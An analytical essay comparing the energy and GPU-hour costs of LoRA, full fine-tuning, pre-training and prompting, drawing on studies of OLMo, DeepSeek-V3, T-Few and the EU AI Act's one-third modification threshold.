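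Qwen3-8B is the exception, with its test energy falling by 3%. It also had the largest gain on MMLU, where the model has to write its answer. Perhaps its answers became shorter after training, which offset the extra energy used by the adapters, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

If unmerged adapters cause the extra energy use, merging them would remove most of it. Some operators have a good reason not to merge. Thinking Machines points out that one server can keep a single copy of a model in memory with many adapters and answer requests for all of them together. Merging would require a full copy of the model for each task.

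### Two ways to rank the models

Sudhi and colleagues compare accuracy with energy in two ways, one of which is the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on both measures. They count each model before and after training as separate options, which gives 26. Nine are on the front, five tuned and four untuned, and none of the nine are Gemma models.

The front doesn't distinguish between a model that narrowly misses it and one that is far behind. Whether a model is on the front can also depend on tiny differences. The untuned Qwen3-0.6B is on it with 48.7% accuracy because it used about 1% less energy than the untuned Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 60.9%.

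The other method, Concentric Incremental Rating Circles (CIRC), gives every option a rating from 1 to 5. It rescales accuracy and energy efficiency so that the worst of the 26 options gets 0 and the best gets 1. It then calculates the distance from an ideal option that is best at both:

d = √((1 − a)² + (1 − e)²)

Here a is the rescaled accuracy and e the rescaled efficiency. A model's rating depends on which of five equal-width rings around the ideal point it falls in. The untuned Llama-3.1-8B has a = 0.797 and e = 0.663, so its distance is 0.39 and its rating is 4. Training raised a to 0.816 but reduced e to 0.376, so the distance grew to 0.65 and the rating fell to 3.

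CIRC weights accuracy and energy equally, which is hard to defend for medical questions. It gives a rating of 2 to both the tuned Qwen3-14B, the most accurate option, and the untuned Gemma-3-270M, whose 24.9% accuracy is about what guessing would achieve on four-option questions. When the researchers raised the weight on accuracy to 0.7, accurate large models moved closer to the ideal point.

Both methods leave out training energy, which equals the energy used by 3 to 31 passes through the tests, depending on the model. Including it would make the tuned models look worse unless they answered many questions. Training can still save energy overall if it lets a smaller model replace a larger one. The tuned Qwen3-4B was almost as accurate as the untuned Qwen3-14B and used 23 Wh less per pass, so after 47 passes it would have saved the 1.07 kWh used to train it.

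### Fewer operations can take longer

*Tug of Watts* doesn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, so it can't show whether LoRA saved energy. The operation count suggests a saving of up to a third, but LoRA was slower in Ko's timings. With texts of 512 tokens, the forward and backward passes of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-xl took 222 ms with LoRA and 177 ms with full fine-tuning, a difference of 26%. LoRA was 47% slower for the 345-million-parameter GPT2-medium and 36% slower for the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. With texts twice as long, the gap for TinyLlama narrowed to 11%.

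Ko attributes this to the way GPUs schedule work. The adapter adds multiplications to the main one, which run one after another, and each added multiplication is too small to use the whole chip.

Zhu and colleagues measured where the time goes in a layer of width 4,096 with an adapter of rank 16. Multiplying by the frozen matrix took 59% of the time in the forward pass and 60% in the backward pass. The rest went to the adapter's multiplications and to simple steps such as adding its output to the main result. These operations move a lot of data but do little arithmetic on it. The adapter's first multiplication performs about 16 operations per byte moved, while an H100 needs about 295 to use its arithmetic units fully. Adding the adapter multiplied the layer's memory traffic by up to 2.64.

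If each large product takes one unit of time, full fine-tuning takes three units. Given these shares, LoRA's two large products and the adapter together take 1/0.59 + 1/0.60 ≈ 3.4 units. By this rough estimate, the layer takes about 12% longer with LoRA, even though it does a third less arithmetic.

Better software can reverse this result. Zhu and colleagues combined several of the small steps so that the GPU reads the data fewer times, which made LoRA layers 1.27 times faster on average. That speedup would reduce the 3.4 units to about 2.6, fewer than full fine-tuning needs.

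Both Ko's timings and this estimate leave out the weight update at the end of each training step. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while LoRA updates only the adapters, so LoRA's disadvantage over a complete step is probably smaller than 26%.

### Equal energy, measured on BERT

A longer step doesn't necessarily use more energy. A GPU waiting for data draws less power than one calculating at full speed, so Ko's LoRA runs would have used the same energy as full fine-tuning if they had drawn 20% less power. In *LLMs on a Budget*, Gogineni, Suvizi and Venkataramani capped their GPUs at 300 W during fine-tuning. Power fell by 33% but throughput by only 5.55%, which works out to about 29% less energy for the same work.

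Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues (2026), in *EURO-5K*, compared the energy used by LoRA and full fine-tuning. They trained BERT and Legal-BERT, a version pre-trained on legal text, to find sentences in European Union law that oblige someone to report to an authority. Five runs with different random seeds used between 0.065 and 0.076 kWh in total with either method. LoRA trained only 2.3% of the parameters, but they explain that the adapters' extra computation lengthened training and offset the saving.

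LoRA used the same energy as full fine-tuning on this task but was less accurate. The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of flagged sentences that are correct with the share of correct sentences that the model finds. BERT scored 0.865 with full fine-tuning and 0.773 with LoRA, a drop of 0.092, and Legal-BERT's score fell by the same amount.

The learning rate may be part of the reason. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. For BERT, Koniaris and colleagues used a LoRA rate only half their rate for full fine-tuning. But they chose each rate through a search of 50 trials, so a higher rate may not have helped. Each trial used five seeds, so if the trials were similar to the final runs, the search for one model and method took about 3.5 kWh, 50 times as much as the final runs.

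### When less memory means fewer GPUs

All the models that Ko timed, and both BERT models, are small enough to train in full on one large GPU. For larger models, LoRA's memory savings may matter more than its operation count. Based on the figures for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, full fine-tuning needs at least 14 GPUs with 80 GB each, while LoRA needs two. More GPUs have to exchange more data, and the BERT measurements in the previous section showed that this can raise total energy considerably. LoRA therefore probably saves energy at that size, but no study here measured both methods on such a large model.

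*A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a smaller experiment that supports this, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a gaming GPU with 24 GB of memory. LoRA needed about 23 GB and full fine-tuning about 60 GB, and LoRA was 1.9 times faster. Based on the number of operations, LoRA should be only about 1.5 times faster. Full fine-tuning doesn't fit in that GPU's memory, so some of its extra time may have gone into moving data in and out.

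QLoRA saves more memory by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits instead of 16, while the adapters stay in 16 bits. The program has to convert the stored weights back to a more precise format before each multiplication, which takes time. QLoRA therefore uses less memory but more computation, and it saves energy only if the smaller memory requirement makes it possible to use a more efficient machine.

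LoRA does make fine-tuning possible on cheap hardware. In *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs*, Avinash (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a gaming GPU with 8 GB of memory. Full fine-tuning would need about 24 GB. The longest run processed 1.7 million tokens in 58 minutes and used about 0.09 kWh, assuming the GPU drew 95 W. Estimates for the three settings range from 0.15 to 0.32 joules per token. They are rough because the GPU didn't report its power draw, and they exclude the rest of the computer. The fastest setting processed 1.7 times as many tokens per second as the slowest, so a poor choice of settings can lose more than LoRA saves in theory.

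The choice of model can affect energy use even more. Koniaris and colleagues also used QLoRA to train models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on the reporting obligations. Each run used 0.19–0.21 kWh, about 14 times as much as a BERT run. The best of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, reached an F1 of 0.891, against 0.883 for the fully fine-tuned Legal-BERT, a difference that was not statistically significant. A version of the same Llama model scored 0.762 without fine-tuning, with five examples in its prompt.

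### How much training the task needs

LoRA's saving per step is useful only if it doesn't need more steps. Thinking Machines tested this on Llama and Qwen models with ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium datasets, LoRA learned as much per example as full fine-tuning, provided that the adapters covered all layers and had enough capacity for the data. With more data than the adapters could hold, LoRA learned more slowly. In some tests, large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines measured how well the models predicted text, and models that match on this measure can still differ in other ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures.

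The medical questions fit easily within those limits. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, and earlier research that Thinking Machines cites estimates that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter. The adapter could therefore store about 6 million bits, roughly 100 times what the 29,078 answers contain, so a lack of capacity can't explain why the larger Llama models hardly improved.

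*Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) describes a case that probably exceeds the limits. Its researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 732,000 pairs of passages, mostly from scientific papers on energy, using four A100s. Full fine-tuning stopped after 3,040 steps and about six days, or roughly 576 GPU-hours. LoRA stopped after 4,400 steps, 45% more. At about two thirds of the operations per step of full fine-tuning, the LoRA run would have needed 97% as many operations in total, so the extra steps offset nearly all the saving. The researchers did not measure the energy used by either run.

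LoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions but lower on longer answers. On multiple-choice questions about energy, the original model scored 73%, the fully fine-tuned one 86% and the LoRA version 89%. Human experts also rated the facts and technical content of longer answers from 0 to 10. Full fine-tuning raised that score from 3.83 to 4.76, while LoRA raised it only to 4.03, a gain that could be chance. The adapters had 10.5 million parameters and covered only part of the attention mechanism, while the training text ran to billions of tokens. Thinking Machines' results suggest that LoRA would learn weakly under those conditions. It seems that LoRA was enough for choosing among given answers but that storing new facts took full fine-tuning.

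The GPU-hours needed to adapt the same model can vary greatly with the amount of data. Sudhi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA in three GPU-hours. *Resource Usage and Cost Analysis*, part of the documentation for FinLoRA, a project on financial tasks, lists 56 to 64 GPU-hours on smaller GPUs for a LoRA run. The full run for EnergyGPT took about 576 GPU-hours. The GPUs differ, so the ratios are approximate, but the differences are far larger than the third of the computation that LoRA can save.

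In *Sustainable Federated Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, Ribeiro, Moreira and colleagues (2026) directly varied the amount of training. In federated learning, several participants train on their own data and send only the resulting model changes to a server, which averages them. The researchers simulated 50 participants on one GPU, training models of 135 million and 360 million parameters to recognise unusual entries in computer logs. In each of 50 rounds, five participants trained for either 10 or 100 steps.

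The longer training used about six to eight times as much energy. On an A40 and an RTX 6000 Ada it added little accuracy, because the models were already close to the maximum after the shorter training. An A100 used less energy, but its models were less accurate, so the results aren't comparable. The measurements leave out the energy that real participants would use to communicate. Training for more steps in each round lets participants send updates less often, so the best number of steps may be higher outside a simulation.

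With 100 steps per round, even the 135-million-parameter model used more than 6.9 kWh on the A40. Sudhi and colleagues used 2.75 kWh to train a model 100 times larger on the same type of GPU. They trained for at most five passes over the data, or about 4,500 steps, while the simulated participants took 25,000.

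## What a general model costs before anyone adapts it: OLMo and DeepSeek

Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on medical questions took only 2.75 kWh because Alibaba had already trained the model. Many users don't fine-tune at all. In the now-dominant design, a developer pre-trains one large model on trillions of tokens about every subject it can find, trains it further to follow instructions, and freezes the weights. Someone who wants to sort film reviews can then describe the task in a prompt, perhaps with a few examples, without needing a labelled dataset or searching for a learning rate. In exchange, the developer spends energy and GPU-hours in advance on every ability that any user might want.

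Developers call the later part of a general model's training post-training, and it usually has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own attempts at problems, and a program rewards the good ones. A hospital might run the same supervised fine-tuning procedure on its own questions, so "fine-tuning" can refer to either the developer's training or the user's. The developer's post-training happens once per release and serves every user, so its energy and GPU-hours count towards the general model. A user's fine-tuning serves one task and has to be run again for each new one.

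### Metering the OLMo models

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, releases the weights, data and code of its OLMo models. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) adds figures for the energy, carbon and water involved in creating models with 20 million to 13 billion active parameters.

They logged the power of the GPUs in one server more than once a second, scaled it up to all the servers in the run, and multiplied by the data centre's PUE, 1.2 in Texas and 1.12 in Iowa. For carbon, they used grid figures of 0.332 and 0.352 kg per kWh. Water followed a similar formula:

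water = GPU energy × PUE × (litres per kWh for cooling + litres per kWh at the power plants)

The Texas site cools its servers in a closed loop, so the researchers set the first term in the brackets to zero. Power plants account for the rest, at 1.29 litres of water per kWh in Texas and 3.10 in Iowa. Nvidia doesn't publish the emissions from making its GPUs, so the researchers borrowed an estimate of 463 kg per GPU and spread it over a four-year life.

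The final training runs used 913 MWh, including 157 MWh for OLMo 2 7B and 230 MWh for OLMo 2 13B. Including the preparatory experiments and the hardware, the total was 493 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2.8 million litres of water. The carbon and water figures for the 13B model are about 25% higher than its energy use and the Iowa rates imply. Multiplying by the PUE twice would produce this difference (1.12² ≈ 1.25), so it is probably a calculation error, though it hardly affects the total.

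Developers who assume that GPUs draw full power throughout training, as Meta did for its Llama models, overstate the GPUs' energy use. Morrison and colleagues found that the GPUs drew just over 600 W of a possible 700 W during training, but about 100 W whenever the program saved a copy of the model. They measured only the GPUs, so their figures are a lower bound on the total energy used.

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) tried to fix this in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, a follow-up on the newer Olmo 3 models. They multiplied GPU energy by 1.74 to cover the rest of the computing equipment, and then by the PUE. By their count, Olmo 3 emitted roughly 8 times as much carbon as the earlier series, which they attribute to larger models and a more complicated process. Some of the increase comes from adding the 1.74 factor, and the ratio would be about 5 if the earlier figures also included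 it.

### The runs that nobody downloads

Before each final run, developers train many trial models to choose settings and data. For the earlier OLMo series, Morrison and colleagues counted 813 such runs, which took 680,000 GPU-hours and 459 MWh. That is 33% of the energy used by trial and final runs combined. The split is somewhat arbitrary, because the "final" runs include six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting those six as trial runs raises the trial share to 40%.

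For Olmo 3, which comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters, development took 82% of the GPU-hours.

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4,074,000 | 1,285,000 | 68% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,000 | 62,000 | 97% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 93% |
| Preference training | 67,000 | 2,000 | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413,000 | 115,000 | 92% |
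| Total | 8,335,000 | 1,485,000 | 82% |

Mid-training is a short continuation of pre-training on selected text. In the table, mid-training also includes the extension to longer documents. The final mid-training runs are small, but the team tried many data mixtures before settling on one.

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* describes this as a rise from about 50% for the earlier series, but the earlier paper's 50% was the ratio of development energy to final-run energy. Development's share of all GPU-hours in that paper was 41%, so the share has doubled. High development shares also appear at other organizations. Morrison, Smith and Strubell cite an analysis of financial disclosures from three major AI companies, which put final training runs at only 10–23% of research computing. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss family of open models, lists about 2 million GPU-hours of logged training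 runs out of 9 million allocated to the project.

A published figure for "training" a general model usually leaves all this out. Task fine-tuning has the same problem on a smaller scale, as the 24 trial runs in Strubell's case study showed.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the share of post-training

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a large mixture-of-experts model, with an unusually clear account of its GPU-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives them for the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market:

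- Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, or 95.6% of the total.
- Training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, or 4.3%.
- Post-training took 5,000, or 0.2%.

The much-quoted price of $5.576 million is the total of 2,788,000 GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Both figures leave out earlier research and trial runs. If those took up the same share of the total as in Olmo 3, the real total would be more than five times higher, but DeepSeek hasn't published the data needed to calculate it.

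On these figures, general post-training added very little to the compute total. Models that reason at length before answering need more of it, at least for some developers. DeepSeek put the training of R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, at 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, about 5% of the combined total for the two models. Olmo 3 allows a closer comparison because the institute made two versions of the same model, Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which reasons first.

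| Model | Post-training GPU-hours | Share of final runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 25,200 | 2.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 12,500 | 4.9% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 114,600 | 9.4% |

Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the difference. In the 32B Think model's run, one group of GPUs generated the model's attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, one token at a time. Another group used the results to update the weights. Generating the attempts took about eight times as long as updating the weights, so the second group was idle roughly three quarters of the time and drew only 130–220 W per GPU. Generation used 87% of the energy in the stages specific to the Think version.

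The headline finding of *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* is that post-training a reasoning model takes 17 times as much energy as post-training an ordinary one. That ratio is for the 32B model (98,464 kWh against 5,659 kWh). For the 7B model, it is only 1.8. The comparison also excludes a round of supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples that both the reasoning and ordinary versions went through. Including that round lowers the 32B ratio from 17 to 4.

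Even the 9.4% may be low. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that after the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1. That took about 113,000 GPU-hours, more than the 95,900 that the energy study counts for all reinforcement learning on the 32B Think model. The definition of a "final" run is also flexible. The team ran supervised fine-tuning at four learning rates in parallel, with each run using 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The energy study counts two of those runs as final because the team merged the resulting models.

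Post-training also took a much larger share of the development work than of the final runs. It accounts for 9% of the GPU-hours in Olmo 3's final runs but 21% of the GPU-hours overall. The institute used about 4.9 million more GPU-hours on an American supercomputer to generate example answers and filter problems for post-training. Those GPUs were slower and drew less power, so the hours aren't comparable, but at the published emissions rate the work used about 2.0 GWh, compared with 1.9 GWh for all the final training runs together. If development runs drew as much power as final runs at the same stage, post-training and its data used about 30% of the 12.3 GWh used for Olmo 3.

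This is not a general law. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 250,000 GPU-hours for a new open model, of which post-training took 4,000, or 1.6%. The share seems to depend on how much reinforcement learning a developer does, and developers have a strong incentive to do more. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes three successive versions of Claude Sonnet that were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, so most of the improvement probably came later in training.

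### What 10²⁶ operations means in GPU-hours

Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish GPU-hours, but Anthropic has given a ceiling on computation. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. To convert this into GPU-hours, we need an assumption about speed. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per GPU,

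10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million GPU-hours

The assumed speed is realistic for pre-training on H100s. The chip's rated peak is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and Ettinger and colleagues reached 41% of that with the 32B model. Pre-training the model took 1.05 million GPU-hours, and the ceiling is 66 times that. At the same 1.35 kWh per GPU-hour, the ceiling would equal about 94 GWh.

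This is an upper bound only for the models under the ceiling, and only if the assumed speed holds, which it might not. A post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification that the 10²⁶ operations include reinforcement learning, which uses GPUs much less efficiently. In the post-training of *EngGPT2*, the GPUs stayed well below 10% of peak. If a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations ran at 8% of an H100's peak, the total would rise from 69 million to about 97 million GPU-hours. On the other hand, many of the models used considerably fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The ceiling also doesn't cover the exceptions to "most", which may well be the largest models.

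### Dividing the pre-training among its users

Pre-training Olmo 3 32B used about 1,423 MWh, roughly 500,000 times the energy of the largest medical LoRA run. Pre-training BERT used only about 390 times the energy of fine-tuning it on MNLI. Whether fine-tuning is negligible depends on how one accounts for the pre-training energy.

One way to account for this energy is to divide it among everyone who adapts the model. Among 1,000 organisations, each one's share is 1,423 kWh, and a fine-tuning run of 2.75 kWh adds 0.2%. Among a million, the share is 1.4 kWh, and the same run makes up two thirds of each organisation's total. Nobody knows how many people will adapt a model that anyone can download, so this share is largely a guess.

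Dividing the training energy by queries is no easier to interpret, because a query's own energy use depends on how requests arrive. Morrison and colleagues served their models on one H100 and calculated how many queries would emit as much carbon as the training had. For OLMo 2 7B, this took 20.9 billion queries when all the requests arrived at once and the GPU could process them in large batches, but only 1.05 billion when one request arrived per second. The second figure is about 20 times lower because each query used more energy. Spread over a billion queries, the 157 MWh of training adds about 0.16 Wh to each, slightly more than the 0.15 Wh that a query used at one request per second.

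The other way is to treat pre-training as already spent, so that a user choosing what to do next counts only the energy and GPU-hours of fine-tuning. I think this is the right rule for that decision. It is a poor rule for assigning responsibility, because if every user applies it, nobody accounts for the 1,423 MWh, even though developers train the next model because they expect people to use it.

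An organisation choosing between fine-tuning a model and giving the same model a knowledge base can leave pre-training out of the comparison, because it is the same for both options. Pre-training matters when the options start from different models, such as a small specialised one and a large general one. It also matters for designs that use lookup to reduce pre-training itself, because leaving it out would hide the saving.

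Any division of a model's training energy also depends on which total is used. For Olmo 3, the total could reasonably be 1.9 GWh for the final runs or 12.3 GWh for everything. For *Apertus 1.5*, the developers continued pre-training their earlier models instead of starting again, which used 1.1 GWh, compared with about 5 GWh for the original pre-training. The total before post-training is therefore 1.1 GWh, or about 6.1 GWh if the original pre-training is included.

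### The European one-third rule

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold under which someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far short of this threshold. When all the weights are trained, the 6ND rule applies to both the original training and the modification, and the number of parameters cancels, so the modifier would need about a third as many tokens as the original developer used to reach it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need about 5 trillion. The full fine-tuning run for EnergyGPT took 576 GPU-hours on A100s. At the speed used in the Commission's worked example,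 that is about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.04% of the compute used to train the original model. Even the continued pre-training of Apertus used only about 22% as much energy as the first round.

If the modifier doesn't know the original computation and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed figure instead. This is a third of 10²³ operations for most models and a third of 10²⁵ for those that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The second figure is about as much computation as DeepSeek-V3's entire pre-training, so very few users of a closed commercial model could reach it.

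The rule is a sensible way to decide who is responsible for a model, because a hospital with a small adapter shouldn't have to document Meta's training run. But it misses the combined energy use of many small runs, because it applies to each modifier separately. About 770 runs the size of EnergyGPT's would together use a third of Llama's original computation without making anyone a provider. Bahi and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation.

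Those who count as providers must record the model's known or estimated energy consumption in their technical documentation. If they don't know it, they may estimate it from the computation used. A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification. Providers must give the documentation to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it. The Act exempts openly licensed models from this duty unless they pose systemic risk. Olmo 3 has the most detailed public energy account of any model discussed here, but its developers would not have had to record any of it, because the model is openly licensed and its training used well under the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

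## Training once against paying on every query: T-Few and its successors

Fine-tuning a model for a task uses energy once, while using a longer prompt, or a larger model that can do the task without fine-tuning, takes extra energy on every query. The better choice therefore depends mainly on the number of queries.

### T-Few against GPT-3

In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) compared GPT-3, given worked examples in its prompt, to a fine-tuned version of T0, and counted the operations each required. T0 is an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on many tasks written as instructions. They named their fine-tuning recipe T-Few.

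T-Few freezes T0's weights and trains only a few vectors in each layer. The vectors multiply the attention keys and values and the signals inside the feed-forward network, so each number in a vector strengthens or weakens one signal. All the numbers start at 1, so the model is unchanged before training. After training, a developer can multiply the vectors into the weight matrices, so the tuned model needs no more computation per token than the original.

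In the median task, the prompt for GPT-3 held 41 examples of 98 tokens each, plus 103 tokens for the question and its possible answers. T0 uses one half of the model to process the input and the other half to generate the output. Each token passes through only one half, so T0 needs N operations per token for inference and 3N for training, where N is the number of parameters, instead of the usual 2N and 6N.

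- Training T-Few: 3 × 11 billion × 1,000 steps × 8 sequences × 103 tokens ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations
- One query with T-Few: 11 billion × 103 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²
- One query with GPT-3: 2 × 175 billion × (41 × 98 + 103) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁵

The GPT-3 query needs about 1,270 times as many operations as a T-Few query. The longer prompt accounts for a factor of 40, the larger parameter count for 16 and the difference in architecture for 2. Training T-Few takes as many operations as 19 GPT-3 queries.

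T-Few was also more accurate than GPT-3. On RAFT, a set of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 training examples each, it scored 75.8%, against 62.7% for GPT-3 and 73.5% for a human baseline. On nine other datasets, T-Few scored 72.4% and GPT-3 scored 66.6%.

On those nine datasets, however, T0 matched GPT-3 by scoring 66.9% with no training and no examples in the prompt, and it used the same 1.1 × 10¹² operations per query as T-Few. Nearly all the saving came from choosing T0, and the training added 5.5 points of accuracy. T-Few's accuracy lead over GPT-3 doesn't apply to current models, which do much better from a prompt than GPT-3 did in 2020.

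### What the count leaves out

Before training on any single task, Liu and colleagues trained the vectors on T0's original mixture of tasks for 100,000 steps of 16 sequences. They left this stage out of their figure for training compute, though it processed 200 times as many sequences as training on one task. If those sequences also averaged 103 tokens, the stage took about 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, equivalent to about 3,800 GPT-3 queries. Every later task uses the result, so it would be fair to divide these operations among them. Skipping this stage lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

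The count also leaves out the experiments that produced the recipe, including comparisons with nine other ways of training a few parameters. Because the recipe uses the same settings for every task, users can avoid searches like the 24 trial runs in Strubell's case study.

A server can cache the keys and values of the 41 examples, storing them once and reusing them for every query. GPT-3 then has to process only the 103 new tokens, which takes about 3.6 × 10¹³ operations, so the T-Few training run uses as much computation as about 750 queries instead of 19. Liu and colleagues point out that T-Few still needs far less computation per query. Caching GPT-3's keys and values for 4,018 tokens also takes about 38 GB of storage at 32 bits per number.

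Operation counts probably understate the energy and GPU time the training used. The run took about half an hour on one A100, which is at most 0.2 kWh at 400 W. Performing 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations in that time uses about 5% of the chip's peak speed, a tenth of the share in the European Commission's worked example. Small batches of short texts use a large GPU inefficiently, and the half hour may include loading the model. If GPT-3 answered at 50% of peak speed on similar chips, the training would take as much GPU time as about 190 uncached queries.

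### The break-even count

The same comparison works for any tuned model. The break-even count is the number of queries after which cheaper answers have made up for the energy used in training:

break-even count = (training energy − index-building energy) ÷ (energy per query with the longer prompt or larger model − energy per query of the tuned model)

The index-building energy is zero if the alternative has no knowledge base. If the tuned model uses at least as much energy per query as the alternative, it never offsets the energy used to train it. If it uses less per query, and training took less energy than building the index, fine-tuning uses less total energy from the first query.

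The count also assumes that both options answer equally well. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) applies the same formula to distillation, with tokens instead of queries. It estimates 0.27 joules per token for a model with 1 billion parameters, 0.68 for 7 billion and 1.44 for 13 billion. Replacing the 7-billion model with the 1-billion model would save 0.41 joules per token, so an extra 1 kWh of training would take 8.8 million tokens to recover. But the distilled 1-billion model scored only 0.70 on quality, against 0.90 for the ordinary 7-billion model. The distilled 7-billion model also fell short of the ordinary 13-billion one, so neither could replace the larger model at equal quality and the token count had no practical use.

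If an organisation trains facts into a model and the facts change, it has to use the training energy again, and it loses whatever energy the old version had not yet recovered. Fine-tuning therefore saves energy only if the model answers more queries between changes than the break-even count. For a count of 50,000, that means about 1,700 queries a day with monthly retraining, 7,100 with weekly retraining and 50,000 with daily retraining. With a knowledge base, the organisation has to reprocess only the changed records. This matters for facts that change, such as prices or regulations, but less for a task such as sorting film reviews, where a model can go unchanged for years.

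Trial runs also raise the number of queries needed to recover the training energy. If an organisation makes 24 runs of equal size to find good settings, the first version has to recover 24 times as much energy as it would after a single run. Later versions can usually reuse the settings.

### An 8-billion-parameter model with 3,000 extra tokens

Suppose an untuned model with 8 billion parameters needs 3,000 extra tokens of instructions, examples or passages for each query. Processing them takes 2 × 8 billion × 3,000 = 4.8 × 10¹³ operations. At 10¹⁴ operations per second and 300 W, this takes 0.48 seconds and uses 144 joules, or 0.04 Wh.

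If training the same model to work without those tokens takes 2 kWh, about what the medical run for Qwen3-8B used, the break-even count is

2,000 Wh ÷ 0.04 Wh = 50,000 queries

The example leaves out the energy for search and index building, and it assumes that the answers are equally long and equally good.

Caching can raise the count. A model of this kind reads from left to right, so a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If every prompt begins with the same text, the server can compute the keys and values for that text once and reuse them. If it can do this for a share *h* of the 3,000 tokens, the count becomes roughly 50,000 ÷ (1 − *h*), or 500,000 queries when *h* is 90%.

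Even if the server reuses the stored vectors for all 3,000 tokens, every new token still has to attend to them. For a typical model of this size, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, this adds about 10% to the computation for each new token. Over a question and answer of 300 tokens, the added computation is about 1% of that needed to read the 3,000 tokens afresh. Based on operations alone, the break-even count would rise to about 5 million. The real count would be lower because the server also uses energy to hold the stored vectors in memory and fetch them.

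Caching helps most when the prompt consists of fixed instructions and worked examples. Retrieved passages usually change with each question, and the server can reuse only the part of the prompt before the first difference. If a prompt has 300 tokens of instructions followed by 2,700 tokens of new passages, caching raises the break-even point only from 50,000 queries to about 56,000.

Better hardware and software also change the number of queries needed to recover the training energy. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) cites measurements of 3–4 joules per token for a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on older V100 GPUs. A 70-billion-parameter Llama stored in 8 bits used 0.39 joules per token on H100s. If the energy per query falls tenfold after an organisation has trained its model, it needs ten times as many further queries to recover the remaining training energy. The number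 rises less if the organisation can also train on the newer hardware.

### Long answers can outweigh long prompts

The 0.04 Wh for reading the extra tokens is small compared with the energy used to generate a long answer. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) reports that, on a consumer GPU, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model used 3,590 joules (1.0 Wh) per prompt when it reasoned before answering. A half-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered directly used 98.6 joules.

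The study attributes the 36-fold difference to the reasoning, but model size appears to have mattered more. In its measurements, the larger model generated about 1,970 tokens per prompt and the smaller one about 515, a factor of 3.8. The remaining factor of 9.5 is the difference in energy per token. Even so, if the larger model had stopped after 515 tokens, it would have used about 940 joules instead of 3,590, saving 0.74 Wh, or about 18 times the energy for reading 3,000 tokens in the previous example.

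Fine-tuning may therefore save more energy by shortening answers than by shortening prompts. If the model stayed as accurate without reasoning, saving 0.74 Wh per query would offset 2 kWh of training after about 2,700 queries. A busy commercial service would probably save less per query. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) argues that benchmark measurements overstate the energy that major AI products use, because their operators run the GPUs more efficiently.

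### A small tuned model in place of a large one

In the medical tests of Sudhi and colleagues, a tuned Qwen3-4B was nearly as accurate on average as the untuned Qwen3-14B. It used 0.054 kWh per pass through the tests, compared with 0.077 kWh for the larger model. Training used 1.07 kWh, so replacing the larger model with the tuned one breaks even on energy after about 47 passes.

The paper's appendix gives two figures for the number of questions in a pass, which we need to convert passes to questions. Its text gives 3,773 test questions, supposedly including MMLU, but its table lists 4,862. The difference of 1,089 is exactly the number of MMLU questions, so the 3,773 must exclude them.

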